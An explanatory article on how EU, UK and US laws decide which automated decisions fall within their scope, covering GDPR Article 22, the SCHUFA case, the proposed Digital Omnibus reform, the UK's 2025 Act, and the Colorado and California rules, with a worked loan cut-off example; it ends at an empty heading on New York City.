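# How the law decides which AI decisions count as moral choices

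## What makes a machine decision a value judgement, and how a law's scope works

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to reach a decision, or to prepare one for a person to approve. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, public bodies to handle benefit claims, and makers of driverless cars to steer them through traffic. Many of these decisions involve a moral choice, because some people gain, others lose, and no measurement can show who should. Statutes rarely mention that choice. Legislators have mostly based their rules on criteria that are easier to check, such as whether a person took part in the decision or whether the use appears on an official list. These criteria determine which machine decisions anyone has to examine, but they match the moral weight of a decision only roughly.

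A decision involves a value judgement when it trades one person's interests against another's, or one good against another, so that facts alone cannot settle it. The trade can be hard to spot because it is often built into a number that looks purely technical.

### A cut-off score for 1,000 loan applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants for the same small loan. A statistical model scores each applicant, and the lender refuses everyone below a cut-off. Of the 1,000, 900 would repay and 100 would default, though a real lender could not know this in advance. The model does not separate the two groups perfectly, so the lender refuses some applicants who would repay and accepts some who would default.

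| Cut-off | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted | Approved, repay | Approved, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 100 | 50 | 800 | 50 |
| 600 | 225 | 75 | 675 | 25 |

Moving the cut-off from 550 to 600 prevents 25 defaults but turns away another 125 people who would have repaid in full, which is five wrongful refusals for each default prevented. A better model might reduce that to two or three, but somebody would still have to decide whether preventing one default justified them.

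Suppose a default costs the lender €4,000 and a repaid loan earns it €500. The higher cut-off then saves €100,000 by avoiding 25 defaults and forgoes €62,500 by refusing 125 people who would have repaid, a gain of €37,500. On those figures, the lender should accept up to eight wrongful refusals for each default avoided. But this calculation leaves out the refused applicants' losses. If each of the 125 loses €400, through more expensive credit elsewhere or being unable to buy a car, they lose €50,000 in total, more than the lender gains. Default also hurts borrowers, though. If avoiding debt collectors is worth €1,000 to each of the 25 people who would have defaulted, the higher cut-off comes out ahead by €12,500. The better cut-off changes twice as more of the applicants' gains and losses are counted, even though the model and the applicants stay the same.

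Although these are all sums of money, better data can settle only part of the question. Research could establish what a refusal typically costs, but not whether a euro lost by a refused applicant should count the same as a euro lost by a bank, or whether keeping an adult from a debt he asked for benefits him at all. The cut-off is a technical setting that an engineer can change in a few seconds, but it is also a judgement about whose loss matters more. Whoever sets it makes that judgement, even an engineer who only meant to maximise profit.

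Developers make similar judgements earlier, when they decide what the model should predict. In a study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of a company that wants software to find good employees and must first define "good". If it defines good employees as those who are rarely late, it disadvantages people who cannot afford to live near the office, however well they work. Sometimes nobody makes the choice deliberately. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applicants based on its earlier admissions records, and the program reproduced the staff's past bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

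Even a spam filter involves a trade-off between letting junk through and losing legitimate messages. But people roughly agree on what spam is, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, and mistakes matter little, so hardly anyone would want a regulator to investigate. This is probably the best reason for a law to define its scope by a substitute for moral choice. A law that attached duties to every value-laden decision would cover spam filters as well as loan refusals, while one limited to "serious moral choices" would leave companies and judges arguing over what is moral before any duty applied.

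### What a scope test does

A scope test is the condition that a machine decision or system must meet before a law's duties apply to it. Once the lender's system meets the test, the lender may have to tell applicants that a machine scores them, test the system for errors and bias, or offer a review by a member of staff. Some uses are banned. Other duties are quite narrow. For example, the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, requires an organisation that uses software to read people's emotions to tell them so, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

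The law must also specify who has the duties. The AI Act divides them mainly between two parties, the provider and the deployer (current wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*). The provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A software house that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider and the bank that buys it is a deployer; a bank that builds a system under its own name and uses it is both. (The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but did not change these two definitions.) The division matters here because both parties may contribute to a single value judgement. The software house chooses what counts as a default and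 suggests a cut-off, which the bank then keeps or changes. Zuiderveen Borgesius observed in the Council of Europe study that organisations that buy such systems often find that others have already made many of the important choices.

If a decision falls outside a law's scope test, usually nobody has to examine it under that law. That does not make the decision lawful, because general law still applies, and discrimination law has the widest reach in lending. In Europe it prohibits indirect discrimination, meaning a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, stresses that a practice can be prohibited because of its effect, whatever the intention behind it. So a bank cannot defend itself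 by saying it never meant to discriminate, and the prohibition still applies if the bank puts an employee between the algorithm and the customer.

Suppose that women make up half of the applicants but 90 of the 125 additional good payers whom the lender now refuses. One of those 90 women could argue that the cut-off discriminates indirectly. The lender could reply with what lawyers call an objective justification, arguing that the cut-off is a proportionate means of limiting defaults, which is a legitimate aim. A court weighing proportionality would then face nearly the same question as the one in the table, which is how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one default.

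Few such cases are likely to get that far. A customer refused by a website does not learn why and cannot see whether the bank's system turns down an unusual share of women. The bank may not have noticed either. The law's coverage also has a gap, because most discrimination statutes protect only listed characteristics, and an AI system can sort people into new classes that match none of them. If the 125 have nothing in common except, say, a habit of switching phone contracts, discrimination law gives them no claim, however unfair the sorting may be.

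Two other bodies of general law matter more for driverless cars than for lending. Negligence law makes people pay for damage they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and product liability law makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective goods. A pedestrian injured by a driverless car can rely on both, but a refused borrower usually gets little from either, since courts seldom treat losing a possible loan as damage these rules cover. General law also mostly applies after the harm, and only when someone with the means to complain has noticed it. It rarely requires a lender to justify its cut-off beforehand, and laws with a scope test are meant to fill that gap.

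### From the French act of 1978 to the present laws

The idea of regulating automated decisions as a separate category came from France. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to the scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on its citizens through a single identifier. The government's 1976 draft of a data protection law would have stopped courts and public authorities from basing a decision about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Parliament extended the rule to private companies and made it stricter for courts.

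The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law in January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their sole basis. A bank could therefore use an automated profile if something else also went into the decision, but a judge could not use one even as an aid. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

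French legislators were looking ahead. In their parliamentary report, according to Djeffal, they pointed to American "crime coefficients", worried that decisions would lose their humane character, and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They also conceded that human decisions are fallible. The rule for courts has remained, though its wording has changed. In a later reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government restated it for processing meant to evaluate aspects of someone's personality.

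"Profiling" has since become a technical term for the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. This paraphrases the statutory definition that the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes in its guidance *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, and the AI Act adopts the same definition from EU data protection law. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) divides profiling into two steps. An organisation first infers a pattern, for instance that people with short job histories default more often, and then treats a particular applicant in the light of it.

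Few countries imitated France until the European Commission took up the idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. The Commission gave two main reasons. If powerful institutions made decisions based only on a person's "data shadow", that person would have no influence on the outcome. Officials might also give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and so abdicate their own responsibility. The Commission wrote in 1992 that data processing could assist a decision, but "human judgment must have its place" (quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*).

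The successive drafts, which Djeffal reprints, show how the scope test changed. The 1990 proposal kept the French idea of a decision "involving an assessment of his conduct", which is about as close as any of these texts comes to naming judgement as what needs protection. The 1992 draft replaced this with decisions "adversely affecting" a person, and the final version, Article 15 of the 1995 directive, referred to decisions with legal or significant effects. Evaluation remained only as a description of the purpose of the data processing. The change made practical sense because effects are easier to prove than the nature of a judgement, but it moved the law a step away from its original concern.

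Bygrave breaks Article 15 into four conditions, all of which had to hold. There had to be a decision; it had to have legal effects for a person or affect him or her significantly; it had to rest solely on automated processing; and the processing had to serve to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness. The invented lender's refusals meet all four if its website issues them without any human involvement. Now let a loan officer study every file below 600 and make up her own mind. The third condition fails, and if she happens to agree with the score each time, the same 300 people go without a loan and Article 15 does not protect them. (A signature alone would not be enough, in Bygrave's reading: if nobody actively assessed the machine's result, the decision still counted as automated.)

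The condition about effects excluded minor decisions. The Commission thought, for example, that sending an advertising brochure to people selected by a computer did not significantly affect them. Exceptions narrowed the rule further. A lender could decide automatically if it granted the customer's request, or if it offered safeguards such as a chance for customers to give their views. Bygrave noticed that the first exception might leave customers without a claim even if the automated decision gave them a loan on worse terms than a full assessment would have produced.

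Even for decisions within its scope, the rule gave modest protection. A company that faced an objection had to review its criteria critically, but Bygrave found no duty to change them. Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that an insurer might comply by listing a phone number on its website that customers could call to ask a human to reconsider. He also reported in 2014 that hardly anyone had applied Article 15. The article was still influential because the directive required every member state to adopt such a rule, which made a distinctively French rule the common starting point in Europe.

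Legislators have since taken several approaches. EU and UK data protection law still depends largely on whether a human took a meaningful part in the decision, a test that the EU now sets in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Laws in Colorado, California and New York City depend instead on an algorithm's influence on decisions with serious effects, such as who gets a job, even where a person has the final say. The AI Act relies chiefly on lists of uses that its drafters considered risky. German and EU rules for driverless cars specifically address the rare accident in which a vehicle would have to choose between lives. The UK, the United States and the UN bodies that write vehicle regulations instead consider whether the car as a whole is safe enough, and set no moral rule for that choice.

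## Decisions made without a human: data protection law in the EU and UK

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a bank that lets software refuse a loan needs a special justification. If an employee studies the file and refuses the same loan, Article 22 does not apply, however large the loan or dubious the criteria. This distinction makes sense only if it is wrong in itself, or at least dangerous, for a machine to judge people, whatever it decides.

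### The argument from dignity

The best defence of this view comes from German constitutional law. Lawyers there explain human dignity, which the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares inviolable, by saying that nobody may treat a person as a mere object. In 1969 the German Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea to data. In a case about a household survey, the judges held that the state may not register and catalogue someone's whole personality, because that would treat a human being like a thing to be inventoried. (They let the survey itself stand.)

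Credit scoring can look like a small version of the same wrong. The score groups an applicant with people who resemble her in the ways the lender happens to record. Even if it is accurate about that group, she has no chance to explain that she missed payments while nursing her father. A loan officer could hear this, see that it matters although nobody had planned for it, and change his mind. He would also have to answer for a refusal. The objection is that nobody listened to her, and a better model would not fix that even if it scored her correctly.

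The dignity argument is much weaker for routine decisions. A clerk who looks up an income limit in a table gives the applicant no more of a hearing than a program does, and an applicant whose bank manager dislikes her accent may well prefer the program. So dignity seems to support a chance to be heard by someone with the power to change the outcome, rather than a human decision in every case. Article 22 provides for such a hearing as a safeguard where it allows automation. Much of the current reform dispute is about whether a hearing on request is enough, or whether companies should also have to justify automating the decision in the first place.

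### What Article 22 covers

Paragraph 1 gives people a "right not to be subject" to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR does not define "decision", though recital 71 in its preamble indicates that the word can include a "measure". Until 2023 it was unclear how early in a process a decision could occur.

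The main guidance on "solely" comes from guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection authorities, then known as the Article 29 Working Party, finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee's involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant data. Drivers for Uber and Ola relied on this point with some success before an Amsterdam court in 2023.

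Legal effects are the easier part of the test. A machine that cancels a contract or denies someone child benefit changes that person's legal position. Refusing a loan does not, because nobody has a right to be lent money, but recital 71 lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of what the article covers. According to the guidelines, an effect is similarly significant if it considerably affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, is lasting, or, at the extreme, leads to exclusion or discrimination. Most targeted advertising does not have such an effect, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone already in financial trouble may.

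Article 22 drops the 1995 directive's condition that the processing must serve to evaluate aspects of a person, so it covers other automated processing as well as profiling. The guidelines give the example of speeding fines issued purely on camera evidence, which need not involve profiling. Such a fine has legal effects and no human decides on it, so it can fall within the article even though the only question is whether the car exceeded the speed limit. Article 22 does not apply when a loan officer weighs a family's need against the bank's risk, because a human makes the decision. The absence of a human is therefore an unreliable test for value judgements, since it includes some decisions that involve none and misses some that do.

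The authorities read the "right not to be subject" in Article 22 as a general prohibition, and the Court of Justice of the EU has since agreed. The wording could also have meant that the article protects only people who invoke it. Under a prohibition, the invented lender, which refuses 300 of its 1,000 applicants at a cut-off of 600, needs a justification before it automatically refuses anyone. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the lender could refuse all 300 automatically and wait for complaints.

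Three exceptions allow a company to make a decision automatically: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if refusing the automated decision means getting no loan. Lenders have therefore relied mostly on the contract exception. The authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, so automation does not qualify if a less intrusive method would work as well. They accept, however, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a post may need software to remove the plainly unsuitable ones.

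A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. A company may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case.

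### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the result to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a person, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then referred the case to the Court of Justice, where it became Case C-634/21.

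SCHUFA argued that it only prepared decisions, which its customers then took. This argument has some merit. An applicant with a score of 580 may get a loan from one bank and be rejected by another, because each bank sets its own cut-off. Similarly, a surveyor who values a house does not decide whether the buyer gets a mortgage.

The judges rejected the argument in December 2023. They gave "decision" a broad meaning and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. They also reasoned that if only the bank made a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score to OQ, and the bank would be unable to because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end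 a contract with the person. It left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether a German statute on scoring could authorise the practice.

The judgment focuses on the step that settles the outcome rather than the last step in the process. This is an improvement if the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rule by adding an employee at the end. But the Court did not say what degree of reliance "strongly" requires. Suppose a lender buys its scores from an agency and its loan officers follow them in 290 of 300 refusals. That looks like strong reliance, although the officers may have examined every file and agreed with the score. At 200 out of 300, the answer is unclear. Another difficulty is that the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the scores, which it may be unable to see.

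It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to a bank that calculates its own scores. In OQ's case, one company knew how the score was calculated and another made the decision. A bank with its own model has the knowledge and makes the decision, so the gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller. But if its employees merely pass on the model's results, the customer is no better off dealing with a single company, and there seems little reason to protect her less. In that case it is probably simpler to say that the employees' involvement was never meaningful.

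SCHUFA covers only part of the value judgement in the lending example. It brings the agency's work under Article 22, including its choice of what to predict and which facts to count. The bank still chooses whether to set the cut-off at 550 or 600.

### What a company has to explain

A person subject to an automated decision of this kind can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, the firm objected, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court found that the firm had not told CK enough, and the dispute reached the Court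 of Justice when she tried to enforce that ruling.

The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that one suitable method might be to show how far different data would have changed the result. The invented lender could tell an applicant with a score of 580 that two more years in the same job would have raised her score to 600.

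The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The judges tied this right closely to the right to contest a decision, reasoning that people can hardly dispute a result they do not understand. Such an explanation will help an applicant find errors in her data, such as a wrong address or someone else's unpaid bill, but it will help her much less in challenging the cut-off. She learns that she needed 600 points, but the lender does not have to tell her why it considered five wrongful refusals acceptable to prevent one default. She can ask a human reviewer to make an exception, but the reviewer will normally apply the same cut-off.

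### The proposal to turn the ban into a permission

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. This package is separate from the omnibus that amended the AI Act. The proposal would drop the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and allow such decisions if one of the three existing conditions holds: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent.

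Logically, this changes little, because "no, unless" and "yes, but only if" allow the same decisions when the conditions are the same. But the form could matter in doubtful cases, because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and would have less reason to read the conditions of a permission strictly.

The Commission's change to the contract condition is more substantial. A solely automated decision would count as necessary for a contract whether or not it could be made with human involvement. If the invented lender's staff needed 20 minutes for each application, the 1,000 applications would take about 333 hours, or roughly two people's work for a month. A lender that can afford two employees would struggle to call automation necessary under the authorities' guidelines. Under the Commission's wording, the option of using employees would not affect whether automation was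 necessary.

It is hard to say what "necessary" would then exclude. A lender always has to make some decision before it signs a contract, so almost any lender could meet the requirement if "necessary" no longer referred to the automation but only to the decision. Under the proposal, a company with several equally effective automated methods should still use the least intrusive one, but the comparison does not include decisions made by a human. A lender would, for example, have to prefer a model that needs only payment records to an equally effective one that also reads bank statements.

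National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from the governments' first compromise text of February 2026. But a later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, contained a new Article 22. It restored the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions and again set out the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data. However, its recital 38 still states that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take.

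The May draft restored the form of a prohibition but kept the Commission's main point about contracts. A lender would still have to show that its automated decisions were necessary, but an applicant would gain little by pointing out that an employee could have made them.

### The arguments over the reform

The Commission said it wanted to lower compliance costs and cut procedures while keeping the same protection of fundamental rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a note for the governments' ambassadors. For Article 22, the recital cites legal certainty as the aim. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke more bluntly of getting rid of "regulatory clutter", according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

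A better argument for the change than clutter is that a hearing on request reserves human review for the people who ask for it. The present rule makes a lender pay for reviews that hardly anyone wants, such as those of the 675 good applicants whom the software would approve anyway. If 30 of the 300 refused applicants complain, their reviews take ten hours instead of the 333 needed for all 1,000 files, and a reviewer with 30 contested cases may read them more carefully than one who has to clear every file. The authorities already accept automation for very large numbers of applications, so supporters can present the reform as an extension of that reasoning.

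The weak point is that no human looks at the applications of the other 270 people, who don't complain. Three-quarters of the people refused at the higher cut-off would have repaid, so if complaints were unrelated to who would have repaid, about 200 of these 270 would be good payers. Those who complain are also unlikely to be a random sample, because complaining takes time, confidence and some idea that the refusal might be wrong.

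EDRi objects along similar lines in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), warning that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might shrink to a formality. The data protection authorities base their case on their long-standing reading of Article 22 as a prohibition with narrow exceptions, under which a company must show why it needs to automate. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said that the GDPR changes in general must really clarify what companies have to do while keeping protection high. The contract condition does badly by that standard because, although it would settle whether the availability of a human matters, it would make "necessary" harder to understand.

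Neither side has good data, so the claim that protection would stay the same is a prediction. The Council of the EU recorded that many governments complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, and that they were especially concerned about the GDPR changes. An assessment might have shown how many companies now employ reviewers only because of Article 22, and how often those reviewers change anything.

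Business groups were unhappy with the Council for the opposite reason. In Sweden, Svenskt Näringsliv said in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry statement published in June, urged governments not to sacrifice competitiveness to speed. The Council had expected to settle its position at the end of June but removed the item from the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association that welcomed the delay.

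Negotiations continued after the May draft. Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) that a further attempt at agreement failed on 7 October and that the ambassadors agreed a 179-page negotiating mandate on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

Talks between the two institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), so Parliament may resist loosening Article 22. National leaders had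 wanted the whole package agreed by the end of 2026, which is no longer possible. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018, together with the two judgments.

### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK has already made a similar change that goes further. After leaving the EU, it kept the GDPR in domestic law, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been in force since February 2026.

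A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse loans automatically. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, which can be its legitimate interest in avoiding bad debts. It cannot rely on the newer basis for a short list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime. The lender must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are much the same as the EU's, but in the UK they provide nearly all the protection.

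The old restriction survives for sensitive data. A company that bases a significant automated decision even partly on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. The UK therefore has a second scope test, based on the data used in the decision. This test sensibly singles out the cases where people most fear discrimination, but it matches the moral weight of a decision no better than the first test does. A lender can freely automate the decision to refuse someone a mortgage because of her payment history, but the restriction applies if it counts her diabetes against her when she seeks a much smaller loan.

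The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, first written under the old article, gives more detail on what "meaningful" requires. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, take other factors into account, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

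The table applies the present rules in both places to four versions of the same loan refusal.

| How the lender refuses the loan | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| A website refuses it on payment history alone | Prohibited unless contract, law or explicit consent allows it | Allowed with safeguards |
| A website refuses it partly on health data | Also needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Restricted in a similar way |
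| A loan officer studies the file and often departs from the score | Outside Article 22 | Outside Articles 22A to 22D |
| A loan officer almost always follows an outside agency's score | The agency's scoring is probably covered, after SCHUFA | Depends on whether the officer's involvement is meaningful |

The last row may be the most important. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit and does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. Because the UK statute refers to profiling, they could reach a similar result, but they would do so by asking what the loan officer actually did, whereas the Court of Justice looked at the score.

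Critics such as the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, argued while the bill was before Parliament that it placed the burden on the people least able to bear it. This is the same objection as the one about the 270 applicants who never complain, and British law has no general prohibition to protect such people. The European Commission nevertheless renewed its finding in December 2025, after the new rules became law, that the UK protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. That decision is consistent with the Commission's proposal of the month before.

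British ministers can also adjust the test without a new Act, through regulations that Parliament must approve. They can specify whether particular cases count as having meaningful human involvement, and whether particular kinds of decision count as similarly significant. A minister could bring credit scores that staff approve without real review within the rules, or exclude decisions about small loans.

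## Decisions an algorithm strongly influences: Colorado, California and New York City

A recruiter has one job to fill and 200 applicants. Software ranks them by how closely they resemble the company's best employees. She has time to read 20 applications properly, so she reads the top 20, interviews five people and makes an offer. A human chose the new employee, but nobody read the other 180 applications. If the software marks people down for gaps in their work history, a parent who took time off to raise children could be ranked 150th, and the recruiter would never read her application.

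Situations like this one support a scope test based on influence, because the harm depends on how much the ranking sways the decision, and an employee at the end of the process may change that very little. A law that covers only solely automated decisions is also easy for companies to avoid, since they can add an employee who has the authority to disagree but rarely has the time. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in SCHUFA by interpreting "decision" broadly. Some American lawmakers have instead written influence into the definition.

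Influence is hard to prove, though. The ranking influenced the result only if the recruiter would have chosen differently without it, and nobody repeats a hiring round without the software to find out. Lawmakers therefore have to rely on signs that someone can check, and they have picked different ones.

| Text | Key phrase | What the phrase means |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act (never applied) | "substantial factor" | The output assists in making the decision and could alter its outcome |
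| Colorado, 2026 act | "materially influence" | The output is more than a trifling factor and affects the outcome |
| California, privacy regulations | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement |
| New York City, Local Law 144 and its rules | "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making | The output is the only factor, outweighs every other one or overrules other conclusions |

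### Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 act was billed as the first "comprehensive AI law" in the United States, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. Under the act's definition, a system was a substantial factor if its output assisted in the decision and was capable of altering it. That is broader than the ordinary meaning of "substantial", which suggests a large share, and it could include almost any score that a recruiter looks at.

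The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). One amending bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have limited certain requirements to systems that made a decision or were its "principal basis", but the later act did not include that wording. Legislators postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Then xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged the act in federal court, and Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

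Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. To "materially influence" a decision under the new law, an output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people or by narrowing the options. The old act covered outputs that could have changed the result, whether or not they did.

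The act did not define how small a factor must be to count as trifling. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two standards in August. Under the stricter one, a factor fell outside the act only if its impact was trivial, however much more the other factors mattered. The looser one excluded a factor if independent considerations played a "significantly larger role". Suppose the recruiter gives the ranking a fifth of the weight and her interviews the rest. The ranking clearly counts under the stricter standard, but under the looser one her employer has a good argument that it does not. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), companies would find it easier to stay outside the act under the looser standard.

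The department chose the looser standard in its October draft. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation. Under this standard, as proposed in August, a trifling factor is one that is "not a substantial factor". The rules thus brought back the phrase that legislators had removed, this time with something like its ordinary meaning, and narrowed the act.

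The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, though they are not yet final, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on recruitment. The rules presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores or recommends a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. In the drafts, the presumption applied only if the output also matched the final decision. The version Staney describes drops that condition.

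An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples and interviews everyone, but also sees each candidate's score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review, which it could not do if the manager had simply hired the top name on the list.

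The act covers decisions on education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. A price or other term also counts if it is bad enough to effectively shut someone out. Legislators excluded calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters by name, along with tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. They also excluded advertising and fraud prevention.

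The act covers less than its list of subjects suggests. Most of its provisions do not apply to hospitals and other bodies subject to HIPAA, the federal law on health records, except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital that let an algorithm influence which patients get a scarce treatment would have to give them little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology. It would have far more duties if it used software to hire a receptionist. The exemption has practical reasons, since health care has its own regulators, but it means that the act's main duties do not apply to some of the most serious trade-offs between people.

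### California: a test of the human

California's privacy agency wrote its regulations on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy act. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decisions.

A tool "substantially" replaces human decision-making only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement, which is a narrower definition than the word implies. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, examines it alongside other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently as a result.

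Earlier drafts also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped that wording in 2025, after objections from businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom. The remaining test is closer to the European test of a solely automated decision than to Colorado's. If a loan officer analyses 300 files and follows the score in 290, her bank is outside the California rules, because they depend on whether she analysed the files, not on how often she agreed with the score.

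In California, significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, health care, or work and pay. Unlike Colorado, California leaves out insurance and public benefits, but it covers independent contractors, while Colorado's act requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship. A delivery company that uses software alone to choose self-employed couriers may therefore have duties in Los Angeles but not in Denver.

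The regulations also exempt most small businesses. They apply only to companies that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado sets no such minimum and includes nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan points out.

For employers, California's anti-discrimination regulations are much broader than its privacy regulations. Since October 2025, these rules, written by the state's Civil Rights Council, have covered any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a human make one. If a recruiter reads every application, the privacy regulations may not apply to the tool she uses, but her employer must still keep the tool's data for four years.

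### New York City: the heaviest criterion

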